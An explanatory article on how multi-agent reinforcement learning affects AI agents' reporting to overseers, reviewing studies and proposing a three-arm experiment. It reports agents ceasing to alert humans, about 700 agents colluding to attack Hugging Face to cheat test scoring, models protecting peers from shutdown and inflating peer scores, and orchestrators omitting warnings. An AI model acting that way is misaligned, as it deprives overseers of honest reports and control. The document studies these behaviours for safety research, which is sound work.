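Freezing the subagents reduces the training pressure on them. Suppose the stored answers in the drug-maker tasks wrongly count marketing studies as research. Co-trained subagents would learn to include those studies, because reports that include them lead to higher scores. Frozen subagents would go on reporting research as they did before. The same would hold for any other shortcut that raises the score, such as leaving out a warning that would make the orchestrator abandon a high-scoring but unsound answer.

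The objection is that freezing the subagents moves the training pressure to the orchestrator. Its briefs get their advantages from the same flawed score, so it can learn to write "include marketing studies". If the frozen subagents follow instructions, their reports then contain the same wrong figures as co-trained subagents' reports would. The orchestrator could also learn to leave warnings out of its answer. On this view, freezing concentrates the long-range optimisation in the one instance that directs all the others, and the subagents reliably carry out its instructions.

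Both arguments are sound, because freezing the subagents limits which copies training on the team's score can change, but not what the team as a whole can learn to do. Freezing still has some practical value, since a developer can find an instruction to count marketing studies in the brief, whereas a co-trained subagent could include them without being told. A frozen subagent may also refuse an instruction that a co-trained one would have learned to follow. How much protection this gives depends on how readily the subagents obey and how much the orchestrator can achieve just by choosing among their reports.

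The protection also depends on releasing the same subagents that were used in training. If the developer puts the updated orchestrator weights into the subagent role, the released subagents differ from the ones used in training in what they take into account as well as in skill.

Developers who want better subagents but a narrow incentivized episode can also train the subagents only on grades for their own reports. The episode then ends when the grader scores the report, and the team's result never affects the subagent's weights. However, these subagents no longer learn what this particular orchestrator needs, and training pushes them to satisfy the grader, so an error in the grader's standards affects every subagent trained on its grades.

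## Testing how trained copies treat other instances and their overseers

Tracing the reward shows what training favours, but to find out what a model learned, developers have to run it in situations that training didn't cover. Zarov and colleagues did this with Avalon-M1-Mini, which they had trained in every role on one shared team reward. They tested ten checkpoints between steps 50 and 200, with 30 runs each, on three oversight scenarios and a set of cooperation games.

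### Refusing without reporting

In the takeover scenario, eight agents can revoke a human committee's control. They can also file a concern with an independent inspector-general or petition the committee. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers lose a bonus if they refuse to sign a doctored safety report, and they can alert a regulator. In the cyberattack scenario, agents have an unsolvable task, and other agents pressure them to join an attack that would earn them undeserved credit. They can alert the team running the evaluation.

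| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent revoked the committee's control in 300 runs | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign at every checkpoint | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

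The takeover figures count a run if at least one of its eight agents reports. If the agents decide independently, a rate of 7% means each agent reports less than 1% of the time.

The agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong. Until step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of cyberattack runs. That share fell to 70% at step 200. Zarov and colleagues call the gap between recognising a problem and reporting it "organisational insularity".

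The whistleblowing results depend heavily on which checkpoint is tested. Compared with step 50, whistleblowing was much lower at step 170 but no lower at step 190. The difference between steps 50 and 200 is not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

In the cyberattack test, the step-150 model played the agents urging the attack until step 180, and after that each checkpoint played them itself. This change can't explain the decline in reporting, because the reporting rate had already fallen to 3% or less.

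### Cooperation with other agents

The games don't show agents simply becoming more selfish or more concerned for the group. In the public goods game, agents choose how much of their money to put into a shared pool. The average contribution was about half at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half again at the end. Nobody contributed in the final round in 23% of runs at step 100 and in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

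In the stag hunt, fewer agents chose to cooperate as training went on, and the number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. This happened even though agents wrote more reasoning before choosing, about 1,100 words at the end compared with 700 earlier.

In a game with two rival teams, the share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. Agents shifted most of the freed tokens to themselves and their own team. The pool that would have helped all eight agents never received more than 1%. In a fishing game, agents requested close to the sustainable quota at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed.

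The self-sacrifice scenario puts eight crew members in a shelter with enough air for six. Early in training, more agents left than necessary, causing an average of 0.73 unneeded deaths per run at step 50. The average fell to between 0.03 and 0.30 from step 150 onwards. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, however, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen declined to leave, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven still inside.

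During ordinary training tasks, specialists increasingly planned or offered to help each other, and later offers were often more specific. In one betting task, a specialist noticed that a teammate's model was missing from the shared files, asked about its status and offered to help. In teams allowed five to eight specialists, the share of working time that specialists spent coordinating with each other rose from 4.7% to about 11.7%. The share spent coordinating with the chief executive stayed between 0.9% and 3.1% at every team size. Helping could also raise the shared reward, so these results don't establish the agents' motives.

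### Why reporting might have fallen

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but they say their experiments don't isolate the cause. They had no orchestrator-only or matched single-agent run for comparison. The single-agent attempts mixed into training can't serve as one, because they updated the same weights as the team attempts. The published rates also begin at step 50, so the effect of the first 50 steps is unknown.

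A long run of reinforcement learning on graded tasks might reduce reporting even without a team. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, fine-tuned and aligned checkpoints of the same models and finds that post-training amplifies the "memory curse", a change in cooperation when models see more of a game's history. The memory curse is a different behaviour from reporting, but the finding shows why a change during team training isn't necessarily due to the team reward.

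The time limit is another possible explanation. An agent that stops to write to a regulator has less time to earn reward, and Avalon's agents learned to write more tersely. Flaws in the training environments could also have contributed. Zarov and colleagues merged fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run, and 60 environments had been leaking some of the reference answers. They cite earlier research in which models that learned to exploit such flaws went on to commit sabotage. But the agents almost always refused in the oversight scenarios, which is evidence against a general turn towards harmful behaviour.

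Agents can also act less responsibly in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. Teams of a project manager and eight coders generally sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent with Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models.

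The team members often kept to their own modules. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm to patients or try to fix it. Across all the models, the estimated gap shrank from 24 points to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours. This supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, though the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

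Diffusion of responsibility can't by itself explain a decline from one checkpoint to the next when both are tested in the same team scenario. Training would also have to make agents more inclined to leave it to others to act. The two failed self-sacrifice runs look like an example of this, but there are only two of them.

### Evidence from other models

Agents can put other instances ahead of their own task without any known team reward. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat the test's scoring system. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined partly because they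 were generally inclined to help their "peers". According to Zarov and colleagues, none alerted a human.

Some agents also ran experiments that risked ruining their own task to get information for the "collective". These agents often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told some that their own scores were already beyond saving. The agents that contributed to a general method of cheating could also have benefited from it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from this incident whether a team reward caused it.

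*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models and found that all of them sometimes protected another model from shutdown, against the user's instructions. The prompts only described past interactions with that model. The behaviour was stronger towards cooperative peers, at rates up to 99%, but also occurred with uncooperative ones. One of the eight was Kimi K2.5, whose published recipe trains only the orchestrator. The other seven behaved similarly, so the result is little evidence about the effect of that recipe.

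Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models inflated the scores of weak peers to keep them above a shutdown threshold. A model from the same family as the one being tested is therefore a risky judge for this kind of test.

None of this evidence compares training designs. Zhang's map of representative work, as of May 2026, lists eleven groups of academic training methods, none of which directly studies safety.

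### A test with three arms

A direct test would start three training runs from the same checkpoint. The first would train only the orchestrator, with subagents frozen at the starting checkpoint. The second would co-train a shared network in both roles. The third would train a single agent. All three would use the same tasks, tools, time limits and outcome reward, with no bonus for delegating. Developers would then test each trained model, and the starting checkpoint, as an orchestrator and as a subagent. They should fix the testing steps in advance and also compare checkpoints with similar task scores, since a difference in capability alone might change how a model reports.

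The explanations for a fall in reporting predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Orchestrator-only | Co-trained | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reinforcement learning, or no reward for reporting | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Reward for the team's result | Falls, at least as orchestrator | Falls in both roles | Little change |
| Training in the subagent role | Little change | Falls as subagent | Little change |

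None of the three arms rewards external reporting, so they can't test Zarov and colleagues' hypothesis separately from the effect of long training. That requires a fourth arm in which some tasks reward such reporting. Zarov and colleagues plan to try such a reward. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) already rewards agents in a similar way within a team, for sharing facts that improve the team's predictions. It then tests the model on seven unseen collaboration tasks. Reporting to humans should also be tested on unseen tasks.

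### What to measure

One measure is whether a subagent honestly reports a failed subtask. In the drug-maker example, the latest annual report could be on a page that blocks automated readers, while the previous year's figure is easy to find. The subagent can report the failure or present the old figure as current. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a subagent that couldn't open a World Bank page, and warns that such failures can get lost unless the subagent reports them.

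Developers should score the subagent's report separately from the final answer, because an orchestrator can also ignore a good report. In another case from *Lost in Delegation*, a subagent correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the orchestrator decided the subagent was wrong and the novel had come out in 2022. To test the orchestrator's honesty, developers can give it a report in which the subagent plainly admits failure and check whether the orchestrator tells the user.

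Such honesty can raise the team's score, so the test also needs cases where admitting failure would lower it. In these cases, the old figure happens to match the stored answer and the subagent has reason to expect this.

Developers can also test whether a copy will give up some of its own subtask score to help the team. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides a game they could adapt, in which an agent can either earn a local reward or pay to discover a hidden danger in another agent's task and warn it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid in 99% of cases when the cost was 0.15 and in 4% when it was 0.40, so a test at only one cost could make the same model look generous or selfish, depending on the cost chosen.

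How often Anthropic's Fable 5 paid also depended on the setting. In the full game, it paid in only 6% of cases when the cost was 0.15. With scripted partners and an explicit share of the team's reward, it paid in 98% of the decisions where paying lowered its own payoff.

Developers should also measure the help itself, because team success can be misleading. Malenfant used automatic prompt optimisation on another model, Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant reversed that pattern, team success fell to zero.

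The last measure is whether an agent reports problems to a human. For example, an agent might discover that its team is using leaked answers and have a tool for contacting the evaluators. In some cases reporting should carry no penalty, and in others the team should lose its reward. Running the same cases with one agent and with a team would show how much of any failure to report comes from diffusion of responsibility.

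### How many trials and training runs

Suppose honest reporting falls from 60% in one arm to 50% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 trials

With 30 trials per arm, the chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% is about 12%, and an 80% chance would require a drop to about 26%. Zarov and colleagues' 30 runs per checkpoint were therefore enough to reveal the collapses in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, but could easily have missed a 10-point change. Testing three arms in two roles on three measures, at 385 trials each, takes 18 × 385 = 6,930 trials, and testing the starting checkpoint adds 2,310.

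Agents in the same run influence each other, so they aren't independent trials. With eight agents per run and a correlation of 0.3 between their decisions, the test needs 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as many agents. Each arm would then need about 1,200 agents, or 150 runs, for each measure and role.

More trials can't correct for differences between training runs. If repeating the same training changes the reporting rate with a standard deviation of 5 points, two single runs will typically differ by about 7 points even when the designs have the same effect. Eight training runs per arm, or 24 in total, with about 95 independent trials of each, would restore roughly 80% power. Xu and colleagues needed 3,000 chip-hours to train a four-billion-weight model, so 24 such runs would take about 72,000 chip-hours.

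A small model would keep the test affordable, but the result might not apply to larger ones. In the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents ranged from 1 to 59 points depending on the model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in that task but the smallest in the news task.
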